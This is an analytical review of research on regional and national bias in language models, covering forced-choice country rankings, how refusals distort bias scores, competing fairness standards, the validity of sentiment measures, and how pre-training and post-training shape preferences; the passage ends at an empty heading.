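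Compared with their own averages, all five models favoured the Global South more when writing a video script and the Global North more when given only the bare question. Most rankings come from bare questions, so they may overstate how much a model favours richer countries in other tasks. However, the study included no questions about intelligence. A model could favour Nigeria for culture and Switzerland for intelligence without being inconsistent, and both answers could come from stereotypes.

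### Does a low score mean fairness?

*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models between July and September 2024 on 100 prompts that gave no good reason to prefer either option. In one prompt, airport security had stopped Ali from Pakistan and William from the UK, and the models were asked who had harmless objects. In another, they were asked which of two equally talented football teams, Spain or India, would win. The example prompts all call for a one-word answer.

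The study counts how often a model commits to an option:

score = 10 × (prompts − answers that decline to choose) / prompts

GPT-3.5 chose an option in 95 cases and scored 9.5. Llama 3 scored 7.8, GPT-4o 5.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5, the lowest score. The study treats a higher score as more regional bias, but the score ignores which option the model chose. Saying that Ali had harmless objects counts the same as saying that William did. The invented results below show the problem.

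| Model | Chooses richer country | Chooses poorer country | Declines | Score | Richer countries' share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10.0 | 50% |
| B | 25 | 0 | 75 | 2.5 | 100% |

Model A has the highest possible score but shows no overall lean towards either group. Model B looks much fairer but chooses the richer country whenever it answers. The study's scores therefore measure how often a model chooses without a good reason, not the size of a regional gap. That is still useful, particularly if people use the model to screen job applicants. Mistral 7B's score of 2.6 differs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by only one prompt, and each model answered each prompt just once.

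Marcuzzi and colleagues found a pattern like model B's. Models chose a group less often when offered a neutral option, but the choices they did make were heavily skewed. Even when told to choose at random, the models did not choose the groups equally often.

Refusals can also reverse the apparent direction of a gap. Suppose a model would choose Europe over Africa in 60 of 100 questions, but its safety training makes it refuse half of those 60 because the answers sound insulting to Africans. That leaves 30 choices for Europe and 40 for Africa. Kerche and colleagues classified about 16% of their country comparisons as ties or refusals, which were most common for traits such as stupidity, ugliness and laziness. The rankings on the most offensive questions are therefore based on fewer clear choices than the rankings on safety or political stability.

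The measured gap in refusals can depend on how refusals are detected. In one test in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Llama 3.1 refused 58 of 60 requests about how to treat North Korean people and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. But 20 of the refusals about North Koreans contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe, so a search for the straight apostrophe missed them and gave a ratio of 1.15.

Small changes to the question can also affect whether a model declines to answer. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the items in a social-bias test when only the position of the options changed. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) retested models on questions where they had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models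 got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Questions about vibes have no right answer, but these results suggest that a high rate of abstention is partly caused by the prompt.

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) argues that choosing a middle option is different from declining to answer. A model that says "Both countries are equally good" has made a judgement, while one that says "I can't compare them" has declined to make one. The ten-model study puts both answers in one category. Recording them separately, along with the number of choices for each region, would distinguish model A from model B.

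### "Good" and "bad" countries in historical disputes

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 109 events from disputes between the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union. Each question gave a neutral description of the event and two statements, one from each country's viewpoint. The model could choose either statement, or avoid taking sides by answering that both were equally correct or that both were wrong.

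| Model | US view | Chinese view | Both wrong | Both equally correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71.4% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.0% | 21.4% | 9.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6% | 23.8% | 4.8% | 42.9% |

GPT-4o-mini also favoured the American view in most disputes with the UK and the Soviet Union. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, chose the American view 64% of the time and the Soviet view 28%, so a model does not always favour its developer's country. The figures in the table come from only 14 events, each tested three times, so they are less certain than they look.

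A model may also be choosing based on the statement more than the country. On the Greek Civil War, the American statement names the Truman Doctrine and describes American aid, whereas the Soviet one makes a vague complaint about "certain Western powers". A model could choose the first because it is more specific. When the researchers labelled each statement with its country, GigaChat-Max chose the American view over the Chinese one 14% of the time, down from 71%, and mostly answered that both were equally correct. When they swapped the labels, the other three models chose "both wrong" in 43 to 76% of cases, which is often a reasonable response to a mislabelled statement. Asking the models to be unbiased had little effect.

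*Poli-Bias* avoids the problem of unequal statements by swapping the countries in otherwise identical scenarios. It asked seven models to write legal analyses of invented violations, such as war crimes, with each country in turn as the aggressor. An LLM judge scored how much the two analyses differed, from 0 to 15. Every model's analyses differed more for countries in conflict or political tension than for fictional or uncontested ones, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. For some models, much of the difference arose because they refused the task, or rejected the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries.

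### Comparing the methods on the same models

The closest comparison between free text and forced choices involves two OpenAI models. Its free-text results come from the earlier studies of open questions and charts.

| Model | Free text | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Positive about both groups, with average sentiment about 0.1 higher for the ten most developed places than for the ten least developed | Europe over Africa in 50 of 50 answers about where to meet likable, attractive, moral, intelligent or hard-working people |
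| GPT-4o-mini | More positive about high-income than low-income countries when discussing the same chart | High-income countries near the top for "smarter", but Costa Rica first for "vibes" |

The GPT-3.5 choices come from a small additional test by Manvi and colleagues. Both columns show a gap in the same direction, but a gap of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 is easy to miss, while 50 choices out of 50 look like complete prejudice. Neither number can be converted into the other. The choices also depended on the question. GPT-3.5 chose Africa every time for safaris, wildlife and deserts, and in seven of ten answers about meeting diverse people.

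Manvi and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to list countries that would suit, for example, someone who wanted kind neighbours. This is closer to ordinary use because the model could name any number of countries. The countries it named had a median of 3.15 infant deaths per 1,000 births, compared with 14 for those it left out. But several of the questions were about where to live, so the answers may reflect safety or healthcare as well as the neighbours.

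The methods agree less well elsewhere. Sentiment in the street-scene study did not simply follow wealth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the Global South on subjective traits, but there is no comparable sentiment score for its texts about named countries. Forced choices also don't measure hardship in stories or whether characters control their own lives.

Agreement between two flawed methods is still evidence, but it is weaker if they share the same flaws. Suppose half of all models favour richer countries, and each method gives a positive result for 90% of the models that do and 40% of those that do not. A positive result from one method raises the probability that a model favours richer countries from 50% to 69%. A positive result from the second method raises it to 84% if the methods' errors are independent, but leaves it at 69% if they always err on the same models.

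A forced choice and an LLM judge may well share a flaw, because a positive association with the name "Sweden" could affect both. The GPT-3.5 comparison is less vulnerable to this problem because it used a word list to score the free text.

No study appears to have tested free text, separate ratings and forced choices on the same countries with the same current models. Such a study could ask each model to describe the people of every country, rate them one country at a time, and then choose between countries in pairs. The forced choices should include a nonsense word as a control and an option to decline. If the countries with less positive descriptions also ranked lower, even when the descriptions were scored with country names hidden, the rankings would be some evidence of how the model ordinarily writes about those countries. If only the forced choices showed a gap, it would matter mainly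 to people who ask a model to choose between places.

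## Does a gap show bias, or does it report real differences?

A gap can show bias or reflect real differences, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Calling a gap bias requires a standard for what the scores should have been. Researchers have used four: equal scores for every region (parity), text that people have written about the same places, facts about the places, and opinion surveys. The same texts can count as biased under one standard but not under another. For example, a war may justify sadder news summaries about a country than about one at peace, but it does not justify sadder stories about the country's families or lower ratings of its people's character.

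### Parity

Parity requires no outside data and is the right standard when nothing in a request could justify a difference. No fact about Chad or Norway makes the people there more or less honest, so a model asked to rate their honesty should give both the same rating or decline to rate them. Manvi and colleagues applied this standard to character ratings.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that researchers too often treat any difference between groups as unfair. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. A model that ignores them makes other mistakes, as when Gemini recommended Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. The same words can also do more harm to one group than to another. In one of their test questions, a joke about Africans taking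 out loans to buy food counts as more harmful than the same joke about Europeans. A toxicity scorer that passed a strict place-swap test would have to score the two jokes alike.

Wang and colleagues divide tests into descriptive, normative and correlation tests. Descriptive tests contain questions about the world as it is, such as whether Togo or Sierra Leone had the larger share of Christians in 2010. Normative tests contain questions about what should happen, so their designers must state the values they assume. Correlation tests, such as completing "The woman worked as", don't specify whether the answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. Completing "The Libyan people are" is also a correlation test. Wang and colleagues consider correlation tests useful for finding things to investigate, but too vague to measure whether a model treats groups differently when it should.

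A defender of parity can accept this and limit the standard to questions where countries should get the same answer. For each of its eight topics, Wang and colleagues' benchmark includes 1,000 questions where groups should get the same answer and 1,000 where the answers should differ. A regional version could ask which of two countries had more war deaths last year and in which one parents love their children more. A model should distinguish between the countries only on the question about war. Results on the benchmark's factual half are harder to interpret, because a wrong answer may come from missing knowledge rather than a tendency to avoid distinguishing between groups. For this reason, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) tested ten models on only the normative questions.

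### Text written by people

Comparing a model with human writers shows whether the model adds a slant of its own. Venkit and colleagues scored news articles about ten countries and found a much smaller gap than in GPT-2's stories. In *Unmasking Nationality Bias* (2023), Venkit, Gautam and colleagues then had ten graduate students, instead of software, rate 600 news articles and GPT-2 texts. The students didn't know which were which, and rated each text's portrayal of the country from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive).

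| | France, Finland, Ireland, San Marino, UK | Libya, Sierra Leone, Sudan, Tunisia, Afghanistan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 3.18 | 2.76 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 texts | 3.29 | 2.03 | 1.25 |

These averages come from the published counts of ratings. The paper's text gives 2.97 instead of 2.76, which does not match its table. By the counts, the news accounts for about a third of GPT-2's gap and the model for the rest. The researchers again chose countries with extreme GPT-2 results, so the model's true share is probably smaller.

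The news is a questionable standard of fairness, though. Editors prefer wars and disasters to ordinary life, and English-language coverage of Sudan is often written for people who have never been there. A model that matched the press would repeat this slant to everyone who asked about Sudan. The comparison works better as a one-sided test. A model that is more negative than human writers has probably added negativity, but one that is equally negative may still be biased or may not. The human and model texts should also be of the same kind, so a model's family stories should be compared with stories by local writers.

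Readers' ratings may understate a gap. One student said the five-point scale meant slightly different things for Ireland and Tunisia, because even the low-rated Irish texts dealt with milder subjects. If readers judge each country against its usual news, a grim text about Tunisia will get a higher rating than the same text about Ireland.

### Facts about the places

A summary of the year's events in a country at war needs to cover the war, so a low sentiment score is a sign of accuracy in this case.

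However, facts seldom determine tone. Suppose child mortality in a country has fallen from 12% to 6%. A model can write that the country has halved child deaths or that it still loses one child in seventeen. Both are true, and a model could use the hopeful version for one region and the grim one for another. Nor can much be inferred about one person from facts about their country. Even where most families are poor, a story can describe a family's wedding. The higher rate of hardship in stories set in Sub-Saharan Africa might match real poverty rates, but that would not justify giving a particular character a hard life.

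Researchers can answer the objection about tone by holding the facts constant, as Mahbub and colleagues did when they attributed the same chart to 60 countries. Any consistent difference must then come from what the model associates with the country's name. Some of those associations may be relevant knowledge, since a small fall in unemployment means less in a country where few people have formal jobs.

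### Separating topic from tone

With free text, researchers can't fix the facts in advance, but they can check how much of a gap comes from the choice of topic. Suppose a model writes about culture and conflict in two regions. Texts about culture score 0.9 on average and texts about conflict score 0.3, whichever region they describe. Culture is the topic of 80% of the texts about region A and 50% of the texts about region B, and the rest are about conflict.

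- Region A: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78
- Region B: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

The gap is 0.18, although the model uses the same tone for both regions on each topic. To show this, a researcher can recalculate both averages with a common mix of topics, such as the midpoint of 65% culture and 35% conflict:

- Either region: 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.69

The gap disappears, so all of it came from topic choice. If region B's texts about culture scored 0.8 instead of 0.9, its raw average would be 0.55 and the gap 0.23. With the common mix of topics, the averages would be 0.69 for region A and 0.625 for region B, so tone would explain 0.065 of the gap and topic choice the other 0.165. This split depends on the mix used. Tone would explain 0.08 of the gap with region A's mix and 0.05 with region B's.

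Equal averages can also conceal a difference in tone. In a hypothetical region C, 95% of the texts are about culture and score 0.81, and 5% are about conflict and score 0.21. Its average is 0.78, the same as region A's, even though its texts score 0.09 lower on both topics. A study that compared only the averages would miss this difference.

Whether topic choice is itself a form of bias is harder to settle. If the prompt was only "Write about X", any focus on conflict came from the model, and readers who repeatedly see such text will come to associate the country with war. Reweighting removes the effect of topic choice, so it can make a model look fair even if it writes about war more often for some countries than for others. In the texts Venkit and colleagues gave their readers, the most frequent adjectives for Sierra Leone were "military", "political", "civil", "legal" and "humanitarian"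 in GPT-2's writing, but included "new", "young" and "commercial" in the news.

Places differ in what is worth writing about. A model that wrote about conflict equally often for every region would have to invent it in some places or leave it out in others. "Military" was among the most frequent adjectives for Libya in both the news and GPT-2's texts, so the model did not make up that subject.

The right comparison depends on who chose the topic. If the user asked for news, the mix of topics should follow events, and the reweighted gap is the better measure of tone. If the user left the subject open, the mix of topics is part of how the model portrays the region and should be compared separately, perhaps with the topics local writers choose. A study that reports both the raw and the reweighted gap shows readers how much adjusting for topic changes the result. It should also publish its topic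 labels, because a "conflict" category that covers strikes in one region and massacres in another will make a difference in subject look like a difference in tone.

### Opinion surveys

If a user asks what Americans think of Mexico, the right answer is what Americans tell pollsters. A model that softened the answer to treat all countries alike would be wrong. *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) tests whether models' preferences between countries match people's.

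In the study's main experiment, five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, played a person of each of 193 nationalities and named the country that came to mind for descriptions such as "brutal and sluggish". Countries in the UN's Western European group, which also includes the United States and Canada, made up 36 to 52% of the answers. The researchers balanced the positive and negative descriptions, so a region with no slant would get half its mentions from positive ones. Positive descriptions accounted for 53 to 63% of the Western group's mentions and 30 to 44% of Eastern Europe's. The study describes this as a pro-Western bias in all five models, but in three of them the Asia-Pacific group had a slightly higher share of positive mentions than the Western group.

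The models also answered questions from two 2023 surveys, one by Gallup on how Americans see other countries and one by the Pew Research Center on how people in other countries see the United States. Each comparison covered ten countries. The table gives some results for American personas, with the five models combined.

| Country | Americans with a favourable view (Gallup) | Favourable answers to the survey question | Mentions that came from positive descriptions |
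|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 88% | 100% | 90% |
| United Kingdom | 86% | 100% | 33% |
| India | 70% | 100% | 29% |
| Mexico | 59% | 100% | 7% |
| Iraq | 17% | 17% | 0% |
| Russia | 9% | 18% | 7% |

The rank correlations between the models' survey answers and Gallup's results were high, from 0.76 to 0.88. But two of the models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, gave only favourable answers about six of the ten countries and only unfavourable answers about the other four. Sorting the countries into these two groups is enough to produce a correlation of 0.86, because Americans prefer all six countries in one group to all four in the other. The correlation therefore shows only that the models' answers separate America's friends from its adversaries, which doesn't require them to reflect how much Americans like each country. The answers differed from Gallup's results by 18 to 28 percentage points on average.

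The models did worse at predicting what people in other countries think of the United States. In the Pew survey, favourable views ranged from 44% in Hungary to 93% in Poland. GPT-4o answered favourably every time for nine of the ten nationalities and 99.67% of the time for the British, so its correlation of −0.06 comes from a difference of a third of a percentage point. The other models' correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.69.

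The results for Mexico show how much the wording of a question matters. When asked directly, the models overstated Americans' approval of Mexico by 41 points, but when given a positive description while playing Americans, they rarely named Mexico. The two percentages measure different things, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Still, a researcher could use the first to argue that the models are biased in Mexico's favor and the second to argue that they are biased against it.

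A gap that matches survey results perfectly could still be unfair, because surveys record prejudice along with other opinions. Respondents asked about a country may also be judging its government. Kamruzzaman and Kim treat accuracy about opinion as a secondary goal, and count a model as fair only if it does not systematically erase or stereotype any nation. Surveys are best used as the standard only when a request asks for the views of a particular population. An ordinary request to describe Mexico does not ask for anyone's views, and a Mexican user would have good reason to object if the model answered with American opinion.

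The choice of standard therefore depends on the task:

| Request | Suitable standard | May texts about a country at war score lower? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise this year's news | Facts | Yes, if the events happened |
| Write a story about a family | Parity, with local writers' stories as a check | Not because of the country alone |
| Rate people's honesty | Parity | No |
| Predict Americans' answers to a survey | A survey of Americans | Yes, if Americans' answers are lower |

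### Can neutral text be a sign of neglect?

All four standards require a decision about neutral texts. In *WorldView-Bench*, Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 175 open questions, such as whether wealthy nations have a moral duty to help poorer ones, and used GPT-4o to label the sentiment of the answers towards different cultures. They reason that because safety training makes negative answers rare, a neutral response to a culture "likely means it is not treating that culture equally". Later, they write more cautiously that neutral sentiment generally means neither support nor opposition, but could reflect a lack of preference for a culture.

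When a model usually praises the customs it describes, the absence of praise is informative. Suppose 95% of its texts about Italian customs are positive, while 60% of its texts about Malian customs are positive and the rest are neutral. A study that counted only negative texts would miss this 35-point gap.

But Mushtaq and colleagues did not test the claim, because they report only the overall sentiment of each model's answers, not whether some cultures received more neutral answers than others. Neutral wording also suits many requests, such as one for an accurate account of a funeral rite. Treating neutrality as a failure risks rewarding flattery. Their preferred system, in which a separate AI agent represents each culture and another combines the answers, produced 67.7% positive sentiment, which they take as a sign of appreciation.

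Their measure of attention is more relevant to neglect. They sort the cultural references in a model's answers into eight categories, with shares p₁ to p₈, and calculate how evenly the references are spread:

evenness = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₈ ln p₈) / ln 8

The result is 1 if every category has the same share and 0 if one category has all the references. The models averaged 0.13, the score a model would get if one category took 95.5% of the references and the other seven split the rest equally. Western references far outnumbered those to any other named culture. However, one of the eight categories is "Others", which includes references with no cultural content. An answer that discusses diet only in terms of health can therefore lower the score without being biased against any culture.

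A researcher could test the claim about neutrality by checking whether the cultures described most neutrally also get fewer mentions, less detail and more factual errors. If so, the neutral wording is probably part of a wider neglect of those cultures. Otherwise, it may just be a plain style.

Neglecting a social group is also different from denying that it exists. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) offers a new definition of erasure, and one of its examples is a statement that a social group does not exist. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) tentatively suggests that, under this definition, saying nothing at all might count as an acceptable alternative to such a statement. A study that calls neutral or missing text "erasure" therefore has to explain which meaning it uses.

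### From different scores to people wronged

A sentiment score is at best a stand-in for something like respect, which nobody can measure directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe how some American health systems used predicted costs as a stand-in for patients' need for extra care. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy, because they had not had the same access to care. The system would have been unfair even if the cost predictions had been perfectly accurate.

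Jacobs and Wallach list several kinds of validity that a measure should have. Applied to a regional sentiment gap, the most useful are:

- Content validity: the score should cover everything that matters about a portrayal. Sentiment leaves out condescending praise.
- Convergent validity: the score should agree with other sound measures of the same thing, such as readers' judgements of respect.
- Discriminant validity: the score should not mainly reflect something else, such as how often a region's texts are about conflict.
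- Predictive validity: the score should be related to outcomes that it does not include, such as what readers later think of a country.
- Consequential validity: acting on the score should not do damage. A developer could close a sentiment gap by making texts about wars cheerful.

The students' ratings of GPT-2's texts provide a small test of convergent validity. The students gave GPT-2's portrayals of the European countries one of the two lowest marks 68 times, and its portrayals of the other five countries 219 times. But they judged a text unreasonable, rude or disrespectful about the country 41 times for the European countries and 47 times for the others. Most of the gap in sentiment therefore came from texts that readers found negative but not disrespectful. The students did find more of the texts about the other five countries hateful or aggressive, 23 compared with 9 for the European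 countries. They often disagreed with each other, with kappas of 0.18 to 0.38, so these counts are rough.

LLM judges need the same checks, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to these judges. GPT-4o's labels in *WorldView-Bench* might be consistent without measuring how much a model values a culture.

Even a valid measure does not show that anyone has been wronged. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many did not explain what was harmful about the behaviour they measured. They ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. A finding that Mali scored 0.1 lower than Denmark does not provide this information. A complete claim might be that a model's stories give Malian characters fewer decisions to make than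 Danish characters, that this repeats an old image of Africans as dependent, and that it demeans Malians.

They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm is the unfair distribution of things like jobs and loans. Representational harm includes demeaning a group, showing it in a less favourable light than others, or failing to recognise that it exists. Thirty of the papers gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. There is the same mismatch in a regional study that cites lost tourism or investment as a harm but measures only sentiment.

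Researchers disagree about whether a text can wrong people without affecting its readers. Blodgett and colleagues hold that representational harms matter in their own right, because language helps to maintain social hierarchies. On this view, a text that calls a people stupid wrongs them even if no reader believes it. Corvi and colleagues define representational harms as the real-world effects of a system's behaviour. By their definition, a study that examines only texts provides evidence of behaviour that may cause harm, but still needs evidence or argument for the harm itself.

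For the same reason, more data will not end the dispute over the four standards. Jacobs and Wallach point out that people hold conflicting ideas of fairness, and that arguments over how to calculate it are often arguments about values. Two people can agree on every score and still disagree about whether the model is biased, because one wants every nation described with equal warmth and the other wants descriptions to match events.

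### Praise, and who gets to judge it

Praise can still limit people. If a model always describes the people of one region as warm, musical and relaxed, and those of another as inventive and well organised, both descriptions can get high sentiment scores, even though only the second would help someone in a job interview.

Some people like a flattering image of their country, and tourist boards pay to promote it. It would be odd for researchers elsewhere to tell Costa Ricans to feel insulted by a reputation for good living. But the same reputation may help a hotel owner and hold back an engineer looking for work abroad.

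In existing studies, the people judging the texts are seldom the people the texts describe. Three linguistics graduates ranked the texts about 195 countries for Zhu and colleagues, and the ten readers of GPT-2's texts were all students at one American university. Judges' backgrounds and the context they are given can affect their ratings. One student took personal offence at a passage describing growing Muslim populations as a problem, though others might have marked it as merely negative. Blodgett and colleagues cite an experiment in which annotators were less likely to label tweets in African-American English offensive after learning about the dialect.

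Blodgett and colleagues recommend basing such work on the experience of the communities affected. For a regional study, this means recruiting readers from each country, including minorities and people outside the capital, and asking what they object to before choosing a scorer. Their answers will differ, and publishing the range is more honest than averaging them, because a text that delights half a country and insults the other half can look neutral on average.

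### Effects on readers

No published experiment appears to have measured whether regional differences in model-written text change what readers think of the countries described. The closest evidence comes from interviews with the ten students after each had read 120 texts. One said the texts had made clear how bad the situation in a country seemed to be. Another came away thinking that Sudan was probably poor. A third already saw Libya as fragile and still did, and a fourth formed no impression because the source of the texts was unknown. Venkit and colleagues conclude that the texts shaped readers' perceptions, but they did not measure opinions beforehand, and every student read news articles as well as GPT-2's texts, so the interviews can't show what GPT-2 contributed.

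Experiments on related subjects have had mixed results. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), participants looked at six AI-generated images before answering a question about race or gender. On three of the four questions, people who had seen images from a standard model gave more biased answers than people who had seen none. Images from a more inclusive version of the model reduced bias on all four. Whether the researchers attributed the images to AI or to an artist made no significant difference.

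Small changes in wording may affect readers less. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) used a language model to soften the vocabulary of left-leaning opinion articles. Conservative readers found the softened versions no less biased and no more trustworthy than the originals, although language models simulating readers had reacted strongly. The researchers suggest that people respond more to how an article frames an issue than to its choice of words. If this also holds for texts about countries, readers may overlook a small gap in sentiment but notice when a country is habitually presented only as a problem. The result is also a reason not to use simulated readers where evidence from people is missing.

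A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask several hundred people for their views of a country they know little about, then randomly assign them to three groups. Two groups would each read ten model-written texts about the country, one with the model's usual mix of topics and tone and the other with the mix it uses for a richer country. The third group would read texts by local writers. Researchers would ask everyone again a few weeks later to see whether any difference lasted.

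## Where do the gaps come from, and does anything reduce them?

Models seem to learn much of their tone towards a country from what their training texts say about it. How often those texts mention the country seems to affect local detail more than tone. Post-training and the wording of the prompt also change the results, but most experiments on these two factors concern stereotypes or political disputes, not ordinary text about regions. Some remedies have narrowed a gap on one measure, but no study appears to have shown that any remedy narrows a regional gap in sentiment, themes and rankings together.

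### How often training texts mention a country

A model whose training data contains little about Niger may fall back on generalities when writing about it. Bhagat and colleagues speculate that such shortages explain the regional differences in the stories and travel recommendations they studied. To check, they counted mentions of each country in the Pile, a public collection of training text from 2020, and correlated the counts with features of the models' output. The table gives the results for stories.

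| Feature of the stories | GDP per person, GPT-4 | Mentions, GPT-4 | GDP per person, other four models | Mentions, other four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship | −0.54 | −0.20 | −0.50 to −0.38 | −0.20 to −0.13 |
| Sadness | −0.45 | −0.17 | −0.34 to −0.28 | −0.13 to −0.10 |
| Uniqueness | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.08 to 0.28 | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Number of place names | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.35 to 0.49 | 0.36 to 0.44 |

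In all five models, hardship correlated more strongly with GDP than with mentions, while uniqueness correlated more strongly with mentions than with GDP. For GPT-4, mentions account for about 17% of the variation in uniqueness between countries but 4% of the variation in hardship. This makes sense if more text about a country gives a model more dishes, squares and festivals to name, while the tone comes from something else.

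Richer countries probably also get more coverage, so the two explanations overlap. A partial correlation estimates how closely hardship would follow mentions among countries with the same GDP per person:

partial correlation = (r_HM − r_HG × r_GM) / √[(1 − r_HG²) × (1 − r_GM²)]

If GDP per person and mentions had a correlation of 0.3, adjusting for GDP would shrink GPT-4's correlation between hardship and mentions from −0.20 to −0.05. The same adjustment would lower the correlation between uniqueness and mentions only from 0.41 to 0.36.

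Even an adjusted correlation would not show what causes the gaps. GDP is correlated with poverty, war and the kind of news coverage a country gets, and any of these could produce stories about hardship. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so the Pile is only a stand-in for it. Ambiguous names such as "Jordan" and "Georgia" also distort the counts. A convincing test would be to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of text about the same countries.

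### What the texts say

*Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing* (Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues, 2023) compared the sentiment BERT associates with different nationalities to the tone of its training text. BERT, released by Google in 2018, is a model that fills gaps in sentences. The researchers trained a simple sentiment classifier on BERT's internal representations of sentences that named no nationality. They then used it to score neutral sentences such as "This Syrian person is neutral" and subtracted the score of the same sentence with the nationality blanked out.

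BERT's scores for 30 nationalities and broader groups had a correlation of 0.59 with the average tone of the training sentences that mentioned each group. Their correlation with the number of those sentences was only about 0.05, by my calculation from the paper's counts. "German" appeared in 593,000 sentences and scored −0.21, while "Filipino" appeared in 27,000 and scored +0.22.

The correlation of 0.59 may be too high, because the researchers scored the tone of the training sentences with a classifier fine-tuned on SST-2, the film-review dataset also used to train the classifier that favoured France over Afghanistan. If the scoring classifier and BERT share such associations, these would account for part of the correlation. Hiding the nationalities before scoring the training sentences would show how much of the correlation remains.

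In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured bias in more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. They gave the models pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

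To compare the models with their training data, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures whether two words appear together more often than chance would produce:

PMI = ln [P(both words) / (P(first word) × P(second word))]

Suppose "Italy" appears in one passage in 1,000 and "lazy" in one in 10,000. If the words were independent, they would appear together in one passage in 10 million. If they appear together in four in 10 million, the PMI is ln 4, or 1.39. Doubling the share of passages about Italy without changing their content would leave the PMI the same, so PMI separates what is written about a country from how often it is mentioned.

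The models tended to favour a stereotype when their training text favoured it, even after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. This link appeared very early in training. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the bias score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training and changed little afterwards, including during post-training. The benchmarks cover many kinds of stereotype, including nationality, so the overall result is only partly about countries.

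The political positions that models express also correlate with those in their training texts. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found a correlation of 0.88 on eight policy issues. Most of the models already showed this pattern before post-training.

### What post-training adds

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reach a different conclusion about preferences between states. They tested seven models from seven developers before and after post-training, asking which country in an invented dispute acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. In one dispute, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. They swapped the countries' order and roles, and based their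 main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios in which models usually switched their answer when the question was reversed, as they should if the preference is real.

They report the results in log-odds, here the logarithm of the odds of choosing China over the other country, so zero means no preference. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which corresponds to odds of 0.86 to 1, or a 46% chance of choosing China. Afterwards it scored +2.91, which corresponds to odds of 18 to 1, or a 95% chance. The odds therefore rose about 21-fold. (The paper calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is the final odds.)

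| Chinese model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

The three Western models, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, moved away from China by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent count six of seven models as shifting towards the developer's country or region. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 12.5% of the time. The count also depends on treating a move away from China as a move towards the West. Mistral's post-trained model disfavoured France when prompted in English (−1.46) and favoured it only when prompted in French (+0.45).

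Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and that result depends on the answer format. When the models could first explain their reasoning in a sentence or two, Qwen chose China barely more often than the opposing side, with an average of +0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may reveal an existing preference instead of creating one, because a base model may not express its preferences through multiple-choice answers.

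Favouring one state over another in a dispute is a judgement of a government's conduct. It differs from writing warmly about a region, and it need not depend on a country's wealth. Qwen favoured China over the United States by 4.34 but over Indonesia by only 0.78. A model could side with Indonesia's government more readily than with America's and still write stories in which Indonesian families have harder lives than American ones.

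*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) examined a separate question, cultural fit, by comparing three models' answers with survey responses from the United States, Poland and China. None of the models matched its home country best, and the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, matched Chinese respondents worst of all.

The findings on stereotypes and on disputes can both be right. Pre-training may supply most of the stereotypes, while post-training changes which side a model takes when asked to choose. Researchers could test which stage matters for regional sentiment by prompting successive OLMo 2 checkpoints to continue the same story openings for every country. If the gap in tone or hardship appeared before post-training, post-training could not be its only source.

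### The language of the prompt

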